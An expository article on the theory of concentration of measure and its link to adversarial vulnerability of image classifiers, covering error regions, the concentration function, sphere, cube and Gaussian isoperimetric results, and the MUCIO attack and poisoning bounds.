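# Concentration of measure and adversarial vulnerability: the theory and its measurement under ℓp norms

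## Adversarial risk, error regions and the concentration function

Many probability distributions on high-dimensional spaces show concentration of measure, which means that if a set holds a substantial share of the probability, nearly all of the probability lies within a short distance of that set. Paul Lévy noticed this on high-dimensional spheres. According to the doctoral thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*, the link between his work and the inequalities of probability theory stayed obscure for many years, until Amir and Milman, and then Gromov and Milman, revived interest in it.

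From 2018, machine learning researchers connected concentration of measure with a weakness of image classifiers, which can label ordinary pictures very accurately and still fail when someone alters the pixels slightly. If images concentrate in Lévy's sense, almost all the inputs a classifier gets right lie close to ones it gets wrong, even if it gets only one per cent wrong overall. A small change to nearly any image could then cause an error, and better training could prevent this only by eliminating errors altogether. Whether real images concentrate that strongly has to be measured, and the answer depends on how distance is defined.

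### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. GoogLeNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, classified a picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel value, the researchers worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The change was invisible to a person, but the network classified the new picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The researchers attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. Their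 explanation predates the competing one based on concentration of measure.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. ε is the size of the largest perturbation the adversary may make, measured in the chosen norm.

This research often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of grey-scale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point with 784 coordinates. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each image has 3,072 coordinates. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ sizes are ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. Both come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial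 Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ε = 0.5. ε can be much larger on MNIST because almost all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read a digit when those pixels turn quite grey.

These sizes do not convert into one another. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single coordinate by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Each adversary can therefore make changes that the other cannot, so a measurement under one norm does not determine the result under the other.

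### From the error region to the concentration function

Suppose that inputs x come from a probability distribution μ, the input distribution, and that every input has one true label c(x). A classifier f assigns a label f(x). The error region E is the set of inputs on which the two disagree:

E = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}.

The risk of f is μ(E), the ordinary error rate. The ε-expansion of E, E(ε), is the set of all points within distance ε of some point in E. An adversary who can move an input by at most ε can turn x into a misclassified input exactly when x is in E(ε). The adversarial risk of f is therefore μ(E(ε)), which equals the ordinary risk when ε = 0. The adversarial robustness of f is 1 − μ(E(ε)).

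Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) give these definitions in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, with the technical condition that μ must assign a probability to the error region and its expansions. A more substantial assumption is that each input has one fixed true label. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the definition does not cover problems in which the same input can have different labels.

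Once adversarial risk is the probability of an expanded set, one can forget the classifier and ask about sets in general. How little can a set grow? The concentration function gives the answer:

h(α, ε) = the infimum of μ(E(ε)) over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α.

h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have when the set itself has probability at least α, although, because h is an infimum, this value may only be approached. It is never below α, because a set lies inside its own expansion, and it never decreases as α or ε increases. A space is concentrated when h is close to 1 for modest α and small ε. Textbooks usually fix the starting probability at one half and use the same name, "concentration function", for the remainder, 1 − h(1/2, ε), which is small when the space is concentrated, the reverse of h. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring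 Concentration*, left α free because a classifier that errs half the time is of no practical interest.

The same paper introduced intrinsic robustness, the highest adversarial robustness that any classifier with risk at least α can achieve. Without the lower bound on risk, intrinsic robustness would be 1 for every distribution, because a perfect classifier has no error region for a perturbation to push an input into.

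Intrinsic robustness equals 1 − h(α, ε), and the proof takes two steps.

1. Let f be any classifier with risk at least α. Its error region E has μ(E) ≥ α, so E is one of the sets over which h takes the infimum. Hence μ(E(ε)) ≥ h(α, ε), and the robustness of f is at most 1 − h(α, ε).
2. Let E be any set with μ(E) ≥ α. Define a classifier that gives the true label outside E and some wrong label inside E. Its error region is exactly E, so its risk is at least α and its robustness is 1 − μ(E(ε)). By choosing E so that μ(E(ε)) comes as close as we like to h(α, ε), we bring the robustness as close as we like to 1 − h(α, ε).

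The result depends only on the input distribution and the distance, not on the true labels, so one can hope to study h from unlabelled images. But the second step relies on a classifier that nobody could build, since it gives the true label everywhere outside a set we choose. Prescott and colleagues warn that learning such a classifier from data may be far harder than showing that it exists. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues give the same warning and add that it may be infeasible.

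### A row of points and a grid

Suppose 100 points lie in a row, each with probability 0.01 and at distance 1 from its neighbours. Let α = 0.09 and ε = 1. If the nine errors are consecutive and start at one end of the row, the expansion adds one point and the adversarial risk is 0.10. If they are well apart, the expansion adds two neighbours for each error and the adversarial risk is 0.27. No arrangement has a risk below 0.10, because any set smaller than the whole row has at least one neighbour outside it. So h(0.09, 1) = 0.10, and intrinsic robustness is 0.90.

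If the 100 points are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid and distance is measured by ℓ∞, an adversary with ε = 1 can move one step along each axis at once. Nine errors in a 3-by-3 block in the corner then expand to a 4-by-4 block, for an adversarial risk of 16%. Nine errors spread over every third row and column expand to 81 cells, for a risk of 81%, although both classifiers have the same error rate of 9%. Under ℓ2 with the same ε, diagonal steps are too long, and the risks drop to 15% and 45%.

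For images too, adversarial risk depends on the shape and position of the error region at least as much as on its size. Changing the norm also changes the risk, even when the error region, the distribution and ε stay the same.

### Three meanings of a successful attack

Researchers define adversarial examples in different ways. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by which label each one compares with the prediction on the perturbed input, x′.

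| Definition | The attack succeeds when | Against a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the classifier mislabels the perturbed input | It can never succeed |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the original's true label | It can succeed near a true class boundary |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the prediction differs from the earlier prediction | It can succeed near a true class boundary |

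The concentration function concerns the error-region definition. The other two definitions are easier to use in experiments because nobody has to label the perturbed image. The training method of Mądry and colleagues and the robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard both use the corrupted-instance definition, since they compare the prediction on x′ with the original image's label.

All three definitions agree at an input x when the classifier is right about x and the true label is the same everywhere within ε of x, because c(x′), c(x) and f(x) are then the same label. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions need only the second condition to agree. The three adversarial risks can therefore differ by no more than the probability of the inputs where at least one condition fails. That probability is low for an accurate classifier and a small ε, which is why *The Role of Input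 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions can also give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied random strings of bits and rules that label a string positive when every bit on some list equals 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, which makes the rule look very robust. But the adversary never needs to flip more than 6 bits to produce a misclassified string. Setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1 is usually enough. The string is then truly positive, but the learned rule still labels it negative because dozens of the bits on its own list are still 0.

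Something similar happens on MNIST at the customary ε. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered test digits to change what people saw, and counted a success when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, an automatic procedure succeeded on 21% of 100 digits, and alterations by hand succeeded on 26%. At ε = 0.4 the rates were 37% and 88%. One network in the study had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change permitted at ε = 0.4 could move its answer away from the original label. Its answers matched the human labels on only 12% of the handmade images. The guarantee was sound under the corrupted-instance definition, but the answers that differed from the human labels count as errors under the error-region definition.

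For MNIST at 0.3, one should not treat the definitions as interchangeable, because a perturbation of that size can change the true label of perhaps a fifth of the digits or more. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is a small change, and Croce and colleagues rely on sizes that researchers chose so that the true label should survive any permitted perturbation. It is therefore reasonable to compare h with the published robustness of trained networks on CIFAR-10.

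### Which way each number bounds

Computing h exactly would mean checking every possible set, which is out of the question for images. What researchers can do is search for a set that expands little. Suppose a search turns up a set E with μ(E) ≥ α. Because h is the infimum over all such sets,

α ≤ h(α, ε) ≤ μ(E(ε)),

and, subtracting from 1,

1 − μ(E(ε)) ≤ intrinsic robustness ≤ 1 − α.

One set therefore gives an upper bound on h and a *lower* bound on intrinsic robustness, which is the highest robustness that any classifier with risk at least α can attain. This is easy to get backwards because papers often speak of estimating "limits" on robustness, but a lower bound does not rule out higher values. In the grid, the corner block shows that a classifier with 9% risk can be 84% robust. It does not show that 85% is impossible, because some other arrangement of nine errors might expand less.

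Ruling out 85% requires an argument that covers every set of nine or more cells. For continuous distributions, that argument is usually an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that identifies which sets of a given probability grow least. Such a theorem bounds h from below and so puts an upper limit on robustness. These theorems exist for certain idealised distributions, including spheres and Gaussians, but applying them to photographs requires an assumption about how photographs are distributed.

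There is one situation in which a search settles the matter by itself. The bound h ≥ α holds for every distribution, so a set whose expansion is barely larger than α leaves h almost no room. If α is 0.05 and a search finds a set whose expansion has probability 0.06, then h lies between 0.05 and 0.06 and intrinsic robustness lies between 94% and 95%. The estimate would be nearly exact, and concentration would account for at most one percentage point of adversarial risk beyond the errors that were there already. If the best set found expands to 0.40, the result is ambiguous. The space may be concentrated, or the search may have been poor. (In practice researchers know μ only through a finite sample, so the probabilities in these inequalities carry sampling error as well.)

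Separate methods bound the robustness of a particular trained network. As Croce and colleagues explain, an attack that finds adversarial examples gives an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find more. A certificate, meaning a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the answer, gives a lower bound, often a very loose one. If a search shows that intrinsic robustness is at least some figure, and attacks show that a network's robustness is at most some lower figure, then the true gap is at least the difference between the two. Better searches and better attacks can only increase that difference. However, h does not explain what causes the gap.

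### Concentration of measure and the similarity of distances

Concentration of measure is different from a fact that often goes by a similar name, that the pairwise distances between a fixed number of random points become nearly equal as the dimension grows. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) gives a derivation in which the gap between the largest and smallest distance, divided by the smallest, shrinks to zero roughly as one over the square root of the dimension. Concentration of measure instead concerns the distance from a point to a *set*, for every set that is not too small.

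Concentration of measure implies that distances concentrate, but the converse is false. If you move a point by some amount, its distance to a fixed landmark changes by no more than that amount, and in a concentrated space any function with this property is nearly constant. *Spectral Properties of Radial Kernels and Clustering in High Dimensions* (2019) uses this to show that almost all points of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre. A counterexample to the converse is a set of a thousand equally likely points, every two of them exactly distance 1 apart. For any ε below 1, no subset expands, so h(α, ε) is as low as it can be and an adversary gains nothing.

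The two quantities can also differ greatly in scale. Two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in about 5,000 places, but by Diochnos and colleagues' calculation, about 117 changes are enough to bring half of all such strings into any set of probability 0.01.

A finite sample of images in thousands of dimensions resembles the thousand equidistant points, because the images lie far apart compared with ε. One could choose 5% of the sample as the error region and find that its expansion contains hardly any other sample point, even if the underlying distribution were strongly concentrated. Methods that estimate h from data therefore search only among sets of simple shape, such as rectangles, balls or half spaces, whose probability can be estimated reliably from a sample.

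## Theorems that derive vulnerability from concentration

Long before 2018, mathematicians had proved lower bounds on h for spheres, cubes and several other spaces. That year, researchers began using these bounds to prove theorems about classifiers. Some of the theorems are very strong, but each depends on its own assumptions about the data.

### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a problem whose data they could describe exactly. Inputs lie on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the true label of an input is the sphere it lies on. Take a classifier that errs on a share μ(E) of the inner sphere, where μ(E) is at most one half. Let d(E) be the average ℓ2 distance from a random point of the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere. Then

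d(E) is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate. Since the nearest error is on the inner sphere too, the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

The proof relies on a 1977 result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman that, among all sets of a given probability on a sphere, a cap is the farthest on average from the other points. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Because caps are the extreme case, it is enough to calculate the distance to a cap.

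1. In high dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere behaves almost like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Whichever direction one calls north, nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator.
2. A cap of probability μ(E) therefore consists of the points whose first coordinate exceeds about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.
3. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it has to move about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n to reach the cap.

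For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the distance is about 0.10 at n = 500 and about 0.006 at n = 150,528, the number of coordinates in a colour photograph 224 pixels square. By comparison, when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 at n = 500, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

Better accuracy increases the distance only slowly. At n = 500, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double it. By the same calculation, if at most 1% of the inner sphere may lie within 0.15 (half the gap between the spheres) of an error, the error rate must be below 1 in 100 million.

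Gilmer and colleagues also applied the argument in reverse. The correctly classified points form a very large set, so nearly every error is close to one of them. On the sphere, an adversarial example is therefore an ordinary error, with no special feature that a defence could use to detect it.

All of this assumes that the classifier makes errors. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes none, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its output. That rule requires knowing in advance that length separates the classes, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to learn a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest sample. The method links two points whenever they are at most about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere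 about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. The inner points are therefore all linked to one another, while the outer points have no links. Moving a new point by up to 0.0375 leaves its links unchanged, so a classifier that uses the links to assign labels is robust to perturbations of that size.

The result of Garg and colleagues is consistent with the sphere theorem. They proved that the share of points on which their method fails shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For error rates that small, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grows in proportion to √n and cancels the √n in the denominator, so the bound no longer shrinks as n grows. A classifier can be robust on the spheres, but only if its error rate is far below what image classifiers achieve.

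Unlike points on the sphere, which vary equally in every direction, MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to build a hypothetical error region, a half space that cuts across one of the directions of greatest variation. It contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance to it is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had an average distance of only 1.3. Any upper bound on the average distance for MNIST that depends only on the error rate must therefore be at least 6.59 at 1% error, so it cannot explain why the network's distance was so much smaller. A half space across a direction of little variation contained only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it was 0.084.

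### From half the space to nearly all of it

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem about the error region E of any classifier. The theorem does not depend on the shape of the space. It uses the quantity 1 − h(1/2, ε), the largest probability that can remain outside the ε-expansion of a set with probability at least 1/2.

- If μ(E) > 1 − h(1/2, ε₁), the adversarial risk at perturbation size ε₁ is more than one half.
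- If, in addition, 1 − h(1/2, ε₂) ≤ γ, the adversarial risk at perturbation size ε₁ + ε₂ is at least 1 − γ.

The proof first expands the errors to half the space and then to nearly all of it.

1. Suppose that E(ε₁) had probability at most one half. Let S be the set of points farther than ε₁ from every error. S then has probability at least one half, so its expansion S(ε₁) has probability at least h(1/2, ε₁), which by assumption is more than 1 − μ(E). The space outside S(ε₁) is too small to hold all of E, so some error lies within ε₁ of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S.
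2. E(ε₁) therefore holds more than half the probability. If we expand it by a further ε₂, at most 1 − h(1/2, ε₂), and hence at most γ, remains outside.

Any upper bound on 1 − h(1/2, ε) is enough to derive vulnerability, even if we don't know which sets grow least, but a looser bound gives a weaker result. On the sphere with n = 500 and 1% error, a standard bound of Milman and Schechtman shows that more than half of all points lie within 0.13 of an error and 99% lie within 0.26. The exact calculation with caps reduces these distances to about 0.10 and 0.21.

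The proof also applies to any other set of inputs that someone wants to avoid, such as those a classifier gives a particular label, because it doesn't depend on E consisting of errors.

### Lévy families and the size of a perturbation

A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, with constants k₁ and k₂ such that

1 − h(1/2, ε) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂ε²n)

for every n and ε. If we substitute this into the general theorem, a perturbation of size √(ln(k₁/μ(E))/(k₂n)) is enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs, and a further √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)) reaches one from all but a share γ. Because the error rate appears only inside a logarithm, lowering it tenfold or a hundredfold changes little. The perturbation stops shrinking with n only when the error rate is exponentially small in n, as it is for Garg and colleagues' classifier.

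Mahloujifar and colleagues list many normal Lévy families:

- the sphere, the solid ball and the cube, each with the uniform distribution and ℓ2 distance
- the Gaussian distribution with ℓ2 distance, through the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality
- the rotations of n-dimensional space
- the orderings of n objects
- every product distribution, meaning one with independent coordinates, when the distance counts how many coordinates differ.

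One paper remarks that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. This fits the spaces mathematicians usually study, but it is not evidence about photographs.

Some papers give the required perturbation as order 1/√n and others as order √n because they measure distance in different units.

| Space and distance | Typical distance between two inputs | Perturbation that reaches an error from most inputs |
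|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, ℓ2 | 1.41 | Proportional to 1/√n |
| Standard Gaussian, ℓ2 | √(2n) | Constant |
| Uniform distribution on the unit cube, ℓ2 | √(n/6) | Constant |
| Random bit strings, number of differing bits | n/2 | Proportional to √n |

In each row, the perturbation is of order 1/√n times the typical distance. A perturbation of order √n is small compared with a distance of order n, and one of constant length is small compared with inputs whose length grows like √n.

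The size of the perturbation needed to reach an error at a given n depends on the constants. For product distributions, an inequality of Talagrand's shows that the probability of an input being more than b coordinate changes from the error set E is at most exp(−b²/n)/μ(E), where μ(E) is the error rate. With 1% error, reaching an error from 99% of inputs takes at most 85 changes out of 784 coordinates, or 11%. With 10,000 coordinates it takes at most 303, or 3%, and with 150,528 it takes at most 1,177, or 0.8%. Changing 11% of a small image is noticeable, so the theorem is only impressive when n is large. It also requires independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

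### Random networks

The concentration of rotations can also be applied without a data distribution. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) fixed one input, drew the network's weights at random, and used the sign of the output as the label. The argument is simplest when the activation functions are odd, so that negating the input negates the output.

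1. Rotating the input has the same effect on the first layer as rotating its weights. Common random initialisations, such as independent Gaussian weights, look the same after any rotation, so the chosen input is no more special to the network than any rotated copy of it.
2. Because negating the input reverses the sign of the output, neither sign can occupy more than half of the rotated copies.
3. Rotations concentrate, so from almost every copy a small further rotation leads to a copy with the other sign.

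With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), some perturbation no longer than τ/√(d − 2) times the length of the input changes the sign of the output, unless the output is exactly zero. The dimension d is the number of values at each position of the input. In a fully connected network, d is the total number of coordinates, so for a probability of 90%, the perturbation is at most about 18% of the input's length with 3,072 coordinates and about 2.5% with 150,528.

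In a convolutional network that takes in a colour photograph, however, each position holds only three values. When d is this small, the formula allows a perturbation with a larger norm than the photograph, so the result has no practical use here. Daniely also covers the more common ReLU activation, for networks of any constant depth, but still needs a large number of values per position.

The theorem concerns changes of prediction, since an untrained network has no meaningful error rate. It makes the fragility of networks at the start of training less surprising. Training then fits the weights to the data, which breaks the rotational symmetry the proof depends on, so the theorem no longer applies.

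### Finding a nearby error

Most of these proofs show that a nearby error exists but not how to find it, so they don't establish that an attacker could find one in a feasible amount of time. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm for product distributions, MUCIO, that finds an error in time polynomial in n and the inverse of the error rate. The number of coordinates it changes is within a constant factor of the best possible. The algorithm must be able to draw random inputs and test whether a given input is an error.

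MUCIO starts from a random input and settles the coordinates one by one. At each step it estimates the chance that the finished input will be an error, by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times. It switches the current coordinate to the best value if that would multiply this chance by at least e^λ, or if keeping the existing value would divide it by at least e^λ. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate unchanged.

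To count the changes, Etesami and colleagues followed the logarithm of this chance. The chance starts at μ(E) and ends at 1, so its logarithm rises by ln(1/μ(E)) in total. Each changed coordinate contributes at least λ, and each unchanged one loses at most λ²/2 on average. Hence

λ × (expected number of changes) ≤ ln(1/μ(E)) + nλ²/2.

With the best choice of λ, the expected number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/μ(E))), which is about 303 for 10,000 coordinates and 1% error. (This is for an idealised version that knows every chance exactly. The practical version gives up if a chance becomes too small to estimate, which rarely happens.)

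Simpler searches, such as trying random nearby strings, can fail. Suppose the errors are all the bit strings with fewer ones than average. A typical string is about √n changes away from this set, but flipping bits at random removes roughly as many ones as it adds, so finding an error this way takes exponentially long. Etesami and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm has to test inputs far from the original to find a nearby error.

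They also noted that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. One reason is that pixels are not independent. Another is that MUCIO has to check whether the classifier is wrong about the half-random inputs it tests along the way, and a mixture of a photograph and noise may have no true label.

Independence is a much safer assumption for training sets, because learning theory generally treats training examples as independent draws. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to analyse poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, given a random training set of m examples, has probability δ of producing a classifier with some defect, such as an error on one particular input. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m ln(1/(δγ))) examples,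 and all the replacements can have correct labels. For 50,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.01, the bound is 679 replacements, or 1.4% of the set. The proof expands the set of training sets that produce the defect, and it needs no assumption about how images are distributed. MUCIO makes this attack efficient too.

### Classes spread through a cube

An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem for this cube that does not require the classifier to make any errors. They used the corrupted-instance definition, so an attack can succeed even when the new label is correct for the perturbed image.

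Let U_c be the highest density that class c reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to the uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has U_c = 10. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half the volume of the cube to class c, which must be true of every class except possibly one. Then a random image from class c is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

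1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The points with other labels fill at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube implies that their ε-expansion covers all but at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. Any safe image of class c must lie in the uncovered part, so the probability that an image drawn from the class is safe is at most U_c times the volume of that part.

The formula does not include the dimension n, so at ε = 1 the expansion covers all but 0.03% of the cube, even when n = 150,528 and two random points are typically 158 apart. If classes were spread through the cube, a tiny change would be enough to give almost every image a different label. A perfect classifier would be correct to change the label, because the true classes would border one another almost everywhere. Imperceptible changes would then turn one kind of object into another, which is not how people experience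 photographs.

The theorem guarantees very little for ℓ∞ perturbations. The formula is the same for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, but an ℓ2 perturbation can reasonably have length 10, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1 can turn any image into any other. Shafahi and colleagues remark that for ε below 1 the bound becomes vacuous when n is large. At the usual values of ε, the bound is weak in any dimension. At ε = 8/255, the amount subtracted from 1 is about 5 even when U_c = 1, so the bound is vacuous. At ε = 0.3, it guarantees something only if U_c is below about 3.3.

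A sharper version helps when a class occupies little of the cube. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, so at least one of them receives no more than a thousandth of the volume. But if the classifier is accurate on that class, U_c must be about 1,000 or more, and at 8/255 even the sharper bound covers less than a quarter of the images. Better proofs would not change this much, since Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets expand almost as slowly under ℓ∞ as the bound allows. The next section explains how this follows from the geometry of the cube.

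Shafahi and colleagues used a thought experiment to show that the high dimension in the cube theorem is not by itself a cause of vulnerability. They imagined replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of coordinates by b² and all ℓ2 distances between images by b. A classifier for the large images can average each block and then apply a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shrinks any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so the large images tolerate perturbations b times as long. The best achievable robustness relative to the length of the images is therefore the same for every b.

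Shafahi and colleagues then trained networks on perturbed images of several sizes. Each doubling of the image's width doubled the perturbation that the networks could withstand, and robustness dropped suddenly once ε passed a threshold. These results led them to suspect that the networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because the averaging argument gives the same doubling for any classifier, good or bad. Their comparison of MNIST enlarged to 3,136 coordinates with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072, is more informative. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training on perturbed images, so something other than dimension must explain the difference. They attribute it at least partly to U_c, which they expect to be smaller for the more varied CIFAR-10 images.

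### Data confined to a small volume

Nobody can measure U_c for real images, but it must be enormous, because random pixels practically never form a picture of anything. At n = 150,528 and ε = 10, the theorem gives a guarantee only if U_c is below about 10²⁷⁴. A class spread evenly over a box with sides of 0.995 instead of 1 is close to uniform noise, but its U_c is already about 10³²⁷, so the theorem guarantees nothing even there.

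Such a class would still be vulnerable, because shrinking the whole cube onto the box moves a typical point by only about 0.56. An image in the box is therefore at most slightly farther from another label than the corresponding point of the full cube. A class with a large U_c may be vulnerable even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem is more informative in reverse, as a condition that the data must meet for a classifier to be robust. If a classifier is robust on 99% of a class at perturbation size ε, then 99% of that class must lie in at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's volume. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.03% of the cube, which any recognisable class of photographs surely satisfies.

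In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reply to the impossibility theorems by showing that robust classification is possible when each class occupies a small volume of the input space. They call this condition data concentration, a term that is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which makes robustness harder.

Classes with small volume allow a robust classifier only if they are also far enough apart. The box with sides of 0.995 has a volume of about 10⁻³²⁷ but is still vulnerable, because it spans nearly the full width of the cube in every dimension. The two concentric spheres have zero volume and allow robustness up to 0.15 because the gap between them is 0.3. If every two classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is robust to perturbations of size ε. This does not show that a learning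 algorithm can find such a classifier from a sample.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. If images lie on a surface of low dimension, U_c is infinite and the theorem fails. They suggested thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This works in principle, but the resulting bound is weak. For a class that consists of a single image with 3,072 coordinates, with noise of up to 0.03 added in either direction, the bound guarantees nothing until the ℓ2 perturbation reaches about 37, while two images of pure random noise are typically only 23 apart. The bound is hardly any better for a class that varies in a few dozen directions. A classifier could also escape the theorem by refusing to label most of the cube, but Shafahi and colleagues note that an adversary could still do damage by pushing images into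 the unlabeled region.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) models the data as lying on a low-dimensional surface. For a given classifier, it describes how the share of the data that a perturbation of size ε can push across the decision boundary grows with ε. On a surface of dimension m, and under assumptions about how regular the boundary is, a small increase t in ε raises this vulnerable share by an amount proportional to t^((m − k)/β). Here k is the number of directions along the surface in which the distance to the boundary stays constant to first order, and β describes how quickly that distance grows in the other directions. In the ordinary case, k = m − 1 and β = 1, so the increase is proportional to t.

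The exponent depends on the dimension of the surface, not directly on the number of pixels. The constants in Huang's law depend on the classifier's boundary, so the law holds for both robust and fragile classifiers and, unlike the sphere theorem, sets no minimum for the vulnerable share.

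## Gaussian data, ℓp norms and half spaces

For Gaussian distributions, we can calculate the concentration function h exactly, and half spaces are the sets that expand least. The standard Gaussian has n independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A half space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary, written {x : w·x + b ≤ 0}, where the vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and b sets its position.

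### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let E be any set with probability α under the standard Gaussian, and measure distance by ℓ2. Then

μ(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

with equality when E is a half space. It follows that h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε). According to *On some inequalities for Gaussian measures*, Borell proved this in the early 1970s, and Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it independently.

The equality is easy to check. The standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so we can rotate any half space to {x : x₁ ≤ c}. Since x₁ is a standard normal variable, c must be Φ⁻¹(α), and the expansion moves the boundary to c + ε. It is harder to prove that no other set of the same measure expands less. The original proofs started from Lévy's result that caps expand least on a sphere. The first few coordinates of a random point on a very high-dimensional sphere are almost independent normal variables,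 so a half space under the Gaussian corresponds to a cap on the sphere.

For α = 0.05 and ε = 1, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 1) = Φ(−0.645), which is 25.95%. For α = 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or 84.13%. So at ε = 1, a classifier with 5% error on standard Gaussian inputs can be at most 74.05% robust, and one with 50% error at most 15.87%. In any dimension, the adversary needs at most ε = 1.645 to bring half of all inputs within reach of the 5% that are misclassified. By comparison, two random inputs with 784 coordinates are typically 39.6 apart.

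Balls have the smallest surface for a given volume in ordinary space, but they do worse than half spaces under a Gaussian distribution. The length of a random Gaussian vector with 784 coordinates has a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so a ball around the origin gains probability quickly as it grows. A ball that holds 5% of the probability holds about 41% after an expansion of 1. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, note that half spaces are the only sets that reach the minimum, apart from differences of probability zero. They also use recent results showing that a set whose boundary is nearly as small as possible must be close to a half space.

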